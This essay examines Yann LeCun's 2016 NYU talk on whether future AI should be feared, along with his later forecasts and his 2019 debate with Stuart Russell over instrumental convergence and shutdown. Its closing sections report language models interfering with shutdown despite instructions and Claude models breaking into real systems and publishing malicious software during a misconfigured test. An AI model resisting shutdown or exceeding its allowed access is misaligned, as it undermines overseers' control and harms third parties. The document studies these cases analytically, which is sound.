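# Yann LeCun's 2016 NYU talk "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?"

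## The conference, the talk and the surviving record

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the talk "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" at New York University (NYU) on 14 October 2016, the first day of a conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). LeCun was then head of AI research at Facebook and a professor at NYU. He argued publicly in those years that people worried too much about runaway AI, meaning an AI system that escapes human control and pursues its own ends at people's expense. He shared the session with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread that worry.

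By then LeCun had spent thirty years on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by working through data, according to a press dossier from the Collège de France (2016). His speciality was deep learning, which does this with networks of simple computing units stacked in many layers. The Berggruen Institute's profile, *Yann LeCun*, lists a doctorate in Paris, a postdoctoral post in Toronto, a job at AT&T Bell Laboratories, a professorship at NYU from 2003 and a position at Facebook from December 2013. In January 2016 he and his NYU colleagues had organised a symposium on the future of AI. Tegmark (2016) noted in *The Future of AI* that optimism was a recurrent theme there.

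Ned Block and David Chalmers, both of NYU's philosophy department, organised the October conference with the bioethicist S. Matthew Liao. In the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers sort the ethical problems by how soon they arise. Existing systems raise questions of privacy and bias, and self-driving cars and autonomous weapons will raise questions of safety and responsibility. Their long-term example is the moral status of the machines themselves. They do not include runaway AI among their examples, though one of the questions they set was how best to design AI that aligns with human values.

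Chalmers chaired the opening session, "General Issues", which ran from ten until noon on the Friday. NYU's programme lists Bostrom first, then Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, then LeCun. Three speakers shared the two hours, so LeCun probably had at most about forty minutes, including questions.

In his abstract, Bostrom ranks the arrival of general AI among the most important transitions in human history and says that a good outcome depends on solving technical and political problems. The technical problems had recently begun to get some attention, so he focused on the political ones. He proposed to describe an ideal scenario, ignoring practical difficulties, then more realistic scenarios close to it, and finally what various actors could do to move events in that direction.

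Dignum discussed nearer-term machines. She argued in her abstract that as robots turn from tools into teammates, engineers need to bring moral, social and legal values into the design process and the machine's own deliberation procedures. She held that no single method of ethical reasoning would suit every machine, since the right one depends on how autonomous and socially aware the machine is. Ethics also varies with culture and mostly goes unspoken, so she wanted methods for drawing out the values of designers and other affected people and stating them openly.

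LeCun asked directly in his title whether future AI systems should be feared, but neither Bostrom's abstract nor Dignum's addresses whether the danger is real. Bostrom assumes that general AI would be momentous, and Dignum's abstract does not depend on the answer.

### The dispute before October 2016

Most of the audience would have known the case for fear from *Superintelligence*. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who spoke on the Saturday, summarised it in his abstract. A genuine artificial intelligence would probably improve itself until it was far more capable than people, and so extremely effective at reaching its goals. Programmers could not confidently write human-friendly goals into it, because such goals are too abstract. If its goals did not explicitly favour people, it would wipe them out, without malice, because it had other uses for their resources. Petersen himself thought this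 conclusion too gloomy. He argued that a machine that has to work out its final goals must reason about values, and he expected a very capable reasoner to arrive at ethical ones.

The argument had moved quickly from philosophy into the AI profession. Ariel Conn wrote in *The AI Wars* (2015) that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that this changed within the year as Bostrom's book gained readers and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research. Conn wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's money, so this account comes from a party to the debate. It is also the best record of LeCun arguing the issue in front of his peers before the NYU talk.

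LeCun and Bostrom had already debated in public ten months before they met at NYU, at a December 2015 symposium at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference (now called NeurIPS). The programme, in CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), lists LeCun on two panels that evening. One discussed whether, how and when human-level AI would come. His fellow panellists were Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. The other, "What if we succeed?", considered what research was worth starting at once in case the quest for human-level AI succeeded. Bostrom was also on that panel, and had given a presentation just before it.

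According to Conn's report, LeCun gave two reasons for calm. The first was that human-level AI was remote, so much so that he and Ng did not want to spend time on it. Both raised the prospect of another "AI winter", a period of years in which research stalls. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. LeCun's second reason does not depend on when such AI arrives. He said that people do bad things to each other because of basic instincts, and that machines would not have those drives. He could think of no reason to build curiosity or an instinct for self-preservation into them.

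Legg responded to the policy that seemed to follow from LeCun's forecast, without disputing the forecast itself. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued that for a change of this size it is better to prepare early than to wait until answers are needed. Marcus added that even merely better AI called for preparation, since problems of security and risk had already appeared. Even Ng said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to do it himself. Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to begin safety work and hardly at all about whether to do it. That reading may be a little generous, given who was writing, but it is right that the dispute was about timing, since someone can accept LeCun's view of how far off such AI is and still agree with Legg that preparation should start early.

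### What survives of the talk

Little of LeCun's NYU talk survives in writing. The programme prints an abstract for nearly every speaker but only a title for LeCun. There seems to be no published transcript, and no copy of his slides has been found, so the written record lacks the order of his argument and the audience's questions. NYU filmed the session. The NYU Center for Bioethics' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) advertised a live stream, and the organisers' page links to video.

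Other speakers left fuller records of their talks. Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, published a full text within days as *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, along with a list of the questions he took. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute posted *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which includes his slides, a reading list and the minute at which he begins in the session video.

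Two short reports describe what LeCun said in the room. John Horgan, a science journalist, attended and wrote a Scientific American column about the conference, *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?* *Report on "Ethics of AI"* (Farber, 2016) shows that he was already circulating the column by email on 22 October. Two sentences in the column concern LeCun. According to Horgan, LeCun pointed out that even the most heavily promoted deep-learning programs cannot really learn on their own. The next sentence adds that AI programs still need feedback from people on whether they are right or wrong. It does not name LeCun. It appears to continue his point, but it could be Horgan's gloss.

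In his comic column, Horgan imagines an AI assistant that writes his copy for him. He admits that, as a compulsive sceptic, he would have it pick out remarks about how dumb AI programs are. LeCun appears among these, next to Marcus on computers' lack of common sense. A few paragraphs later, the assistant dismisses worries about superintelligent machines as so hypothetical that they are silly. Horgan does not cite LeCun there, although he would have been an obvious ally. Perhaps LeCun said little that suited the column, or perhaps there was no room, since it also covers sex robots and trolley problems.

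The other report is Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 October and independent of Horgan's. According to Conn, LeCun believed that advanced AI was still a very long way off, and he compared the state of the field to a chocolate cake: researchers could make the icing and the cherry but had no idea how to make the cake. Conn does not say whether this came from the prepared talk or from discussion. The difference could be real, because there was apparently a panel as well. Wolfram's session had one after the talks, and TU Delft's *Ethics and AI*, a page of teaching material, links to a video of Dignum, LeCun and Bostrom in a panel that October. (The page gives LeCun Bostrom's Oxford post and Bostrom LeCun's jobs at NYU and Facebook.)

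Conn also reports that Bostrom distinguished mistakes people can fix afterwards from mistakes they can make only once, and said he worried about the second kind. According to Conn, most participants thought safety work should start right away, no matter when advanced AI might arrive. Legg had given the same answer the year before, and it would have applied to LeCun's remark about the cake as much as to his remarks at NIPS.

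A third account, a post on the technology blog 33rd Square, adds nothing to the evidence about what LeCun said. It embeds videos of all six sessions and describes each talk, mostly by reworking the printed abstracts. LeCun's talk had no abstract, and the post instead uses Horgan's two sentences word for word.

The surviving record consists of the talk's title, a remark about learning without human help, a comparison with a cake and a judgement that advanced AI was far away. All of it concerns what machines could not yet do. Neither reporter mentions LeCun saying anything about motives or about how designers might choose a machine's goals. He gave his views on both elsewhere, including on the NIPS panel and in a set of slides from January 2017. It is a fair guess that a talk with this title used the same arguments, but neither report confirms it.

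### Some terms

Horgan's line about human feedback depends on how a machine learns, and LeCun distinguished several ways. The most common in 2016 was supervised learning, or learning from labels. In *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning*, a set of slides for an industry audience, LeCun (2018) describes it as training a machine by showing it examples and tweaking its parameters when the output is wrong. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the machine, often many millions of them.

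In symbols, let the machine turn an input *x*, say a photograph, into an answer *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* stands for all the parameters together. A person has labelled each training photograph with the right answer *y*, "plane" or "car". Then define

*C*(*w*) = the average, over all the examples, of the error between *f*(*x*, *w*) and *y*.

Training consists of working out which small change to each parameter would lower *C*, making those changes, and repeating this many times. *C* is an example of an objective, the quantity a system is built to maximise or minimise. Engineers call an objective that is to be minimised, like *C*, a cost. The procedure doesn't check whether *C* was a sensible thing to minimise, so the people who defined it have to.

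In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, without labelled answers. It acts, receives a numerical reward, such as a game score, and adjusts itself to get more. LeCun (2018) complained in the abstract of a public lecture, *AI Breakthroughs & Obstacles to Progress, Mathematical and Otherwise*, that the usual version needs too many trials to be practical in the real world. For example, a program can learn to drive by crashing a simulated car a million times, which would be impractical with real cars.

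LeCun placed his hopes in predictive learning, in which a machine is given part of the data and has to predict the rest, such as the next frames of a video or a missing word in a sentence. The formula above still applies, but *y* is now the hidden part of the data, so no person has to supply it. LeCun called this unsupervised learning in 2016 and self-supervised learning later. In the same abstract, he observed that animals and people seem to learn vast amounts about the world by watching it and only occasionally acting.

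Taken literally, the sentence in Horgan's column is too strong, because a game-playing program gets its feedback from the score, not from a person marking its moves. LeCun was more careful in his lecture abstract, where he wrote that almost all the successes of deep learning in perception and language relied largely on labels people had provided. That is probably close to what he told the NYU audience, though he wrote it sixteen months afterwards.

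Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. It arises because people have to write down the system's objective or have the system learn it, and the result may not match what they wanted. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a machine's owner wants a profitable factory, but the machine's only objective is to make paper clips. If it were capable enough, it would turn everything within reach into paper clips. The term "alignment" was still becoming established in 2016. In an early announcement of the NYU conference, the organisers asked how to design "morally beneficial AI", and by the final version they had changed this to AI that aligns with human values. On the Saturday, Wendell Wallach, an ethicist from Yale, asked what engineers lose when they drop the language of ethics for talk of "value alignment".

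Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, including the ability to take on problems nobody programmed it for. The paper-clip machine would have to be at least this capable to threaten the world. At NIPS, LeCun said he did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he did not really know what it meant. Yet by Conn's account he said at NYU that AI this advanced was a very long way off, a judgment that requires at least a rough idea of what is missing.

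## How far machines were from human-level intelligence

The remarks that Horgan and Conn heard at NYU are probably part of an argument about how much a machine can learn from different kinds of feedback. LeCun explained the argument in *A Path to AI*, the slides for a January 2017 talk. He started from the rule that the number of examples a large machine needs depends on how much information it has to predict in each one. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

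| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Bits per example | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 | Icing |
| Predictive | Any hidden part of its input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions | Sponge |

Picking one label from a list of a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because 2^10 is 1,024. A small colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 1.6 million bits. LeCun warned that these are "unreliable bits". Events in a video could often have gone another way, so the frame that followed is only one of many that were possible.

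The last column helps explain the cake analogy in Conn's report. If LeCun meant the same cake in October 2016, he was telling the NYU audience that researchers knew how to use rewards and labels but had not got prediction to work.

He supported the ranking with an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, gave on Reddit in 2014. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds. (That is 32 years, so the figure is right only to the nearest power of ten.) If learning has to set all the connections, it must supply

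10^14 connections ÷ 10^9 seconds = 10^5 constraints per second.

Hinton concluded that only perception could supply the 10^14 bits required. A teacher who provided a ten-bit label every second of a person's life would supply 10^10 bits, a ten-thousandth of that amount. The estimate of 10^14 assumes that every connection needs its own constraint, which is doubtful, since a brain might work well with most of its connections only loosely set. But even if the requirement were a thousand times smaller, labels would still fall short.

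LeCun expected prediction to give machines common sense, which he described as the ability to fill in blanks. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large," anyone who knows how objects fit together knows that "it" is the trophy. If "large" were "small," "it" would be the suitcase. Infants acquire this sort of knowledge without labels. NYU Tandon's *"The Revolution Will Not be Supervised" Promises Facebook's Yann LeCun* describes a seminar he gave while running Facebook's AI research, where he showed pictures of children looking at a toy car that seemed to float. Four-month-olds accept the sight, but babies a few months older are amazed.

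Machines could not yet learn this way from video. When several futures are plausible, a machine minimises its average error by predicting a blurry mixture of them. In 2017, LeCun hoped to solve this with adversarial training, in which one network produces a possible future and a second tries to tell it from the real one. He called the method extremely promising but "far from a complete solution".

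### The forecasts

LeCun thought human-level AI was far off because the main ingredient was missing. "We are very far from making machines intelligent," he said at the seminar. In April 2017 he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were still decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

His estimates have shortened since, though it is hard to say by how much. At Davos in January 2025, he expected a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025). That July, he said that machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain "possibly within the next decade", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He added that five years was the shortest time he could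 imagine for even getting onto a good path to human-level intelligence, and that it would probably take longer.

*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports his most recent forecast, from a lecture in April 2026. He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, without yet having arrived. His estimate was still five years, as it had been nine months earlier. Still, "possibly within the next decade" is much sooner than "decades", and it is a large concession from LeCun, who had given the distance to human-level AI as a reason not to worry.

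At Brown he also said the industry's bet that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, would reach human level was "complete BS." LeCun, who has left Meta (formerly Facebook), has a stake in that dispute because he chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative.

### Prediction worked, on text

Language models learn by the method LeCun called the missing link. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, only slightly more than a label does. But nobody has to label the text, and there are trillions of tokens. Text also avoids the blur because the list of possible next words is finite, as LeCun explained at Davos, so a model can give each word a probability. No comparable list exists for the next frame of a video.

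In March 2024, LeCun wrote in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard, that self-supervised learning had "taken over the world". The point in Horgan's column that deep-learning programs cannot really learn on their own was by then largely out of date, although people had written all the text the programs learned from. LeCun had identified the right method but denied that its greatest success led to human-level AI. He gave three main arguments.

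LeCun has compared the amount of text used to train a model with the amount of visual data a child receives. In the 2024 version, a model trains on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. LeCun assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes over that time. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model was trained on.

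LeCun has since changed the numbers. In an interview clip reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimated the training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each and the optic nerve's data rate at two megabytes a second. Both totals now come to roughly 10^14 bytes, so the child no longer receives fifty times as much data as the model. Models are trained on more text than before, but most of the change comes from LeCun's estimate for the optic nerve, which is a tenth of what it was.

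LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, but his conclusion now has to rest on the kind of data, since the amounts are equal. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about objects, causes and space. This is plausible, but counting bytes does not establish it. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a byte of video may provide much less information than a byte of text. Children born blind also grow up with common sense, though LeCun does count touch and hearing as well as vision. The argument also applies less well to current systems than to those of 2024, because the leading models take in images as well as text.

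His second argument concerns accumulating errors. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a model makes one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun wrote in 2024 that only a major redesign could fix this. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that neither the model nor anyone else corrects them afterward.

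Third, LeCun argued in July 2025 that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, so a hard yes-or-no question gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing out long reasoning before answering partly solves this by using more computation. LeCun replied that people do most of their thinking in a mental model of the situation and need to write it down only in special cases, such as mathematics and perhaps coding.

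### Mathematics against mugs

In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good at. Later results in mathematics have weakened his case. One of his 2024 slides showed an image-generator prompt describing a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Anthropic's model Claude. AI had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May and settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

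The Riemann proof also shows that the error formula fails when errors can be corrected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step. Even at one uncorrected error per million lines, the formula would put the chance of a faultless proof of that length at about one in 24 million. But when a checker finds a bad step, the author can replace it. LeCun could answer that a model paired with a checker is the redesign he asked for.

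Sceptics dispute what the result means. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people understanding, which is an objection to the result's value as mathematics, not to the machine's ability. Marcus (2026), LeCun's fellow panellist at NIPS, makes a more relevant point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, writing that Alpöge guided the work for months and that human-level AI would not have needed him.

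LeCun now treats mathematics as an exception. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is not predictable in this way. He added that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Nam (2026) quotes him in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy". That was not obvious in 2016, and his 2017 slides used a sentence about a suitcase to show what machines lacked.

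Recent evidence points to a weakness in perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a related family correctly on repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. LeCun would expect both findings. The questions are not a fair sample of everyday life, though, because the researchers looked for easy ones on which a failure would be surprising.

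Other tests show similar sources of error. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), visual perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failed attempts and abstract reasoning for only 5%. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16% of the items on every run, and they did worst at counting.

But misreading a picture is different from failing to understand how the world works, and one test closer to LeCun's claim gives the opposite result. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgements, including how a movement changes the answer. On questions about which objects are near others, people scored 71% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 86%. People often gave the answer that had been right before the movement. The comparison is only indicative, because very few people were tested and they answered different questions from the models. Still, these models had no special components for handling three-dimensional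 space, and LeCun's theory gives no reason to expect them to do so well, so the robots remain his best evidence.

Some forecasters think machines are much closer to human-level intelligence than LeCun does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI to take over more and more of AI research and so speed it up.

They and LeCun disagree mainly about whether skill at coding and mathematics can be turned into the abilities AI still lacks. If AI becomes very good at AI research, it could help invent the architecture LeCun is looking for. He could then be right that language models are not enough but wrong by many years about when human-level AI will arrive.

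### Whether distance is a reason to wait

LeCun still relies on his 2016 premise. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Even if that is true, it justifies waiting only if safety work takes less time than the remaining progress in AI and people can tell when to begin. In July 2025 he said that designing objectives and guardrails to keep AI from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem". By his own account, there might be ten years or less to solve it.

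It is also unclear whether anyone would see human-level AI coming. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a post by Yudkowsky noting that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. One bad forecast about mathematics doesn't show that forecasts put human-level AI too far in the future, but it is a reason to distrust a plan that depends on good warning.

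LeCun's argument from gradual progress is better than his argument that human-level AI is far away, because it could hold even if human-level AI were close. He said in Seoul that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight. If so, people would see weaker systems go wrong first and could correct the design, much as engineers made jet aircraft safe. The argument also suggests that some work on today's language models would be wasted if a different architecture replaced them, though the question of what goals to give a machine would remain. LeCun was already addressing that question in January 2017, when his slides included a proposal for an AI's objective.

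Distance from human-level AI is a poor measure of danger, because a system can do harm with only some human abilities. LeCun made a version of this point at Brown. He complained that companies were building agents, systems that take actions in the world, and said this "might be dangerous" because almost none of the agents could predict the results of their actions.

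## Would an intelligent machine seek power or resist being switched off?

LeCun also argued at NIPS that machines will lack people's harmful drives unless designers build them in. That argument would hold no matter how soon human-level AI arrived. He repeated it in early 2016 in an interview with Rolling Stone, which also appeared in Rolling Stone Australia's *The Rise of Intelligent Machines*. There he listed the drives as surviving, reproducing and avoiding pain. He added that designers might well build in empathy instead, because robots would have to deal with people.

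LeCun developed the argument with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence, and in animals it came from natural selection. Horns help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to, and LeCun and Zador think the same is true of intelligence.

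Their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador point to testosterone.

This is a reasonable argument that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power, but it is much weaker on survival. Every animal in the article evolved and tries to stay alive, so we can't infer from them whether an intelligent machine would resist being switched off. Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying to prove theorems about power-seeking machines at the time, later pointed out on his website, TurnTrout, that evolution may well produce a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean nothing else can.

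Separating intelligence from goals does not favour LeCun in particular either. Bostrom separates them too, and concludes that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a disastrous one.

### Harm without malice

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in full a Facebook post LeCun wrote on the subject in February 2016. In it, LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once and no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He also wrote that to take over the world, an AGI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable".

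If someone did build an AI that tried to take over the world, LeCun suggested that engineers could build a specialised AI solely to destroy it. He argued that, given equal computing power, the specialised AI would win because the other would have to use part of its resources on taking over the world. He compared this to a $30 toy that can beat most people at chess because chess is all it does.

LeCun put the whole post between tags marking it as not really serious. Luke Muehlhauser assumed that only the duel between machines was a joke, and ignored it. But LeCun proposed the duel again in 2019 without the tags, so he was probably partly serious about it.

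Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He replied that he knew of nobody worried about malevolent AI. The worry in *Superintelligence* was incidental harm, like that done by Bostrom's paper-clip machine. He quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on how this can happen. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

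For example, suppose a program divides ten units of water between a farm, which gets *x*, and a river, which gets *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its only objective is to maximize the harvest, which grows with *x*. The best solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry even though the objective doesn't reward draining it.

### The next morning at NYU

Russell and Yudkowsky spoke one after the other on the Saturday morning, the day after LeCun. Yudkowsky's institute dates his talk to the Friday, but the programme lists it on the Saturday. In the abstract NYU printed, Russell called for a fundamental reorientation of AI towards provably beneficial systems. He noted that some people disputed the need for this and promised to consider their arguments. He didn't name them, but LeCun is an obvious candidate.

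Yudkowsky argued that it was pointless to ask who would control an AGI before anyone knew how to align one. He expected alignment to be hard even if people gave the machine a sensible task. One reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. The reading list he supplied with the talk includes it under "convergent instrumental strategies". Money and computing power help with almost any project, and a machine can't finish any project once someone has switched it off. A machine might therefore protect itself even if it didn't value its own survival.

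The reading list also covers the shutdown-button problem, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong was the first to study. The problem is how to build a machine that will let people press its off button. The machine has an incentive to guard the button if its objective scores being off lower than carrying on, and to get someone to press it if being off scores higher. To remove both incentives, designers would have to make the two scores exactly equal in every situation the machine might meet.

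### The coffee robot

LeCun addressed instrumental convergence directly in 2019, when he shared his and Zador's article on Facebook and Russell joined the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with given probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. In this one, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no figures, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human switches the robot off is 10%. Then

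value of leaving the human alone = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

value of disabling the human = 1.

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever the chance is above zero. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that designers could prevent the behaviour with "simple terms in the objective". If the objective subtracts a penalty *c* for disabling the human, doing so is worth 1 − *c* to the robot, and it leaves the human alone once *c* is above 0.1. He agreed that cars without brakes would kill people, but asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build them that way.

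Both calculations are right. Russell concludes from his that self-preservation can come from the task itself, so a machine isn't safe just because it lacks evolved drives, while LeCun concludes that the problem is easy to fix. But in this reply LeCun gives up much of his 2016 argument that robots would have no self-preservation instinct unless people built one in. By 2019 he was relying on designers to add something to counteract self-preservation.

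The penalty also covers only the act it names. Zador said a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, which would escape the penalty and still be worth 1. Russell answered that people want to avoid this outcome too. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one. Whether designers can write adequate safeguards is a separate dispute.

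### LeCun's other defences

LeCun listed five replies to Russell in all, and the safeguard terms were only one of them. He also said that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup. But suppose the robot's task lasts a hundred mornings, and each morning there is a 10% chance that the human switches it off for good before it serves. If it leaves the human alone, it can expect to serve

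0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9 cups.

If it disables the human on the first day, it serves 100. The penalty now has to be above 91, whereas 0.1 was enough before. Many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, never end.

LeCun also said that only incompetent designers would build a machine without some way of adding new terms to its objective when it misbehaved. He expected this to be much easier than correcting people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers must rely on teaching and punishment. But a robot that would fetch less coffee after such a change has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown. LeCun's mechanism works as long as the machine can't interfere with it or has no reason to.

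He also pointed out that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus, for example, can kill a person despite having essentially no intelligence. This argument would be more reassuring about a kitchen robot than about software, which can run in many places at once.

Finally, LeCun proposed the specialised defender again, arguing that specialised machines always beat general ones. That is true in chess, where both sides have to play the same game, but a general machine could look for a contest the specialist wasn't designed for. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who was in effect moderating the argument, took Russell to be making a different objection, that a defender could also be misaligned and would be armed. LeCun replied that he had in mind something like a police force with authority over AI systems but not people.

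Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build protector robots. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. In the coffee example, if retaliation stops the robot with probability *r*, disabling the human is worth 1 − *r*, so the robot should leave the human alone whenever *r* is above 0.1. This objection is good for weak machines but less so for stronger ones, because *r* falls as the machine becomes harder to stop.

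LeCun claimed that nobody would give a powerful machine a bad objective. Russell thought the best evidence against this came from LeCun himself, who had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared. He expected mistakes with AI too, just as early jetliners lost wings, but did not expect people to build a threat to humanity by accident.

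By the end they agreed that designers would make mistakes, but disagreed about whether there would always be a chance to correct them. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, and that Russell would not, given the stakes. He added that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

Turner thought everyone in the debate was confused. Russell had described one environment in which disabling the human is optimal, and LeCun had described one change after which it no longer is. Neither example shows how common such cases are. Turner thought they should have fixed the environment, considered a range of objectives the machine might have, and asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce that policy.

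The last clause matters because a trained machine may not follow the best policy. Turner has since warned against treating a reward as the machine's goal. The reward determines how the machine's parameters change during training, but that does not settle what the machine ends up pursuing. LeCun had similarly argued in the debate that nearly all the AI systems of 2019 optimised an objective only in training and then carried out their tasks without reference to it, so they could not depart from their original behaviour. He said that essentially none of them was autonomous.

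### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

That description no longer fits, because language models now work as agents for hours without human help, and researchers can observe what they do when something blocks their task.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down before finishing a simple task. Some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. This counts against LeCun's claim that machines won't resist unless someone builds in an instinct to do so, because no one had deliberately given these models one. Instrumental convergence could explain the resistance, but so could training that rewards finishing tasks above all else.

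The models also resisted more often when the researchers told them that they would never run again, which suggests another source of such behaviour. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots trying to stay alive. A model could pick up something like a survival instinct by imitation, without evolution or a designer's decision, a possibility that LeCun's 2016 argument did not allow for.

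The incidents of 2026 were more serious because they affected real organisations. Anthropic (2026) examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each case, the company was testing whether a Claude model could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

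Anthropic first described these as close to operational failures, in which the models thought they were still inside the exercise. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation for three of them. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

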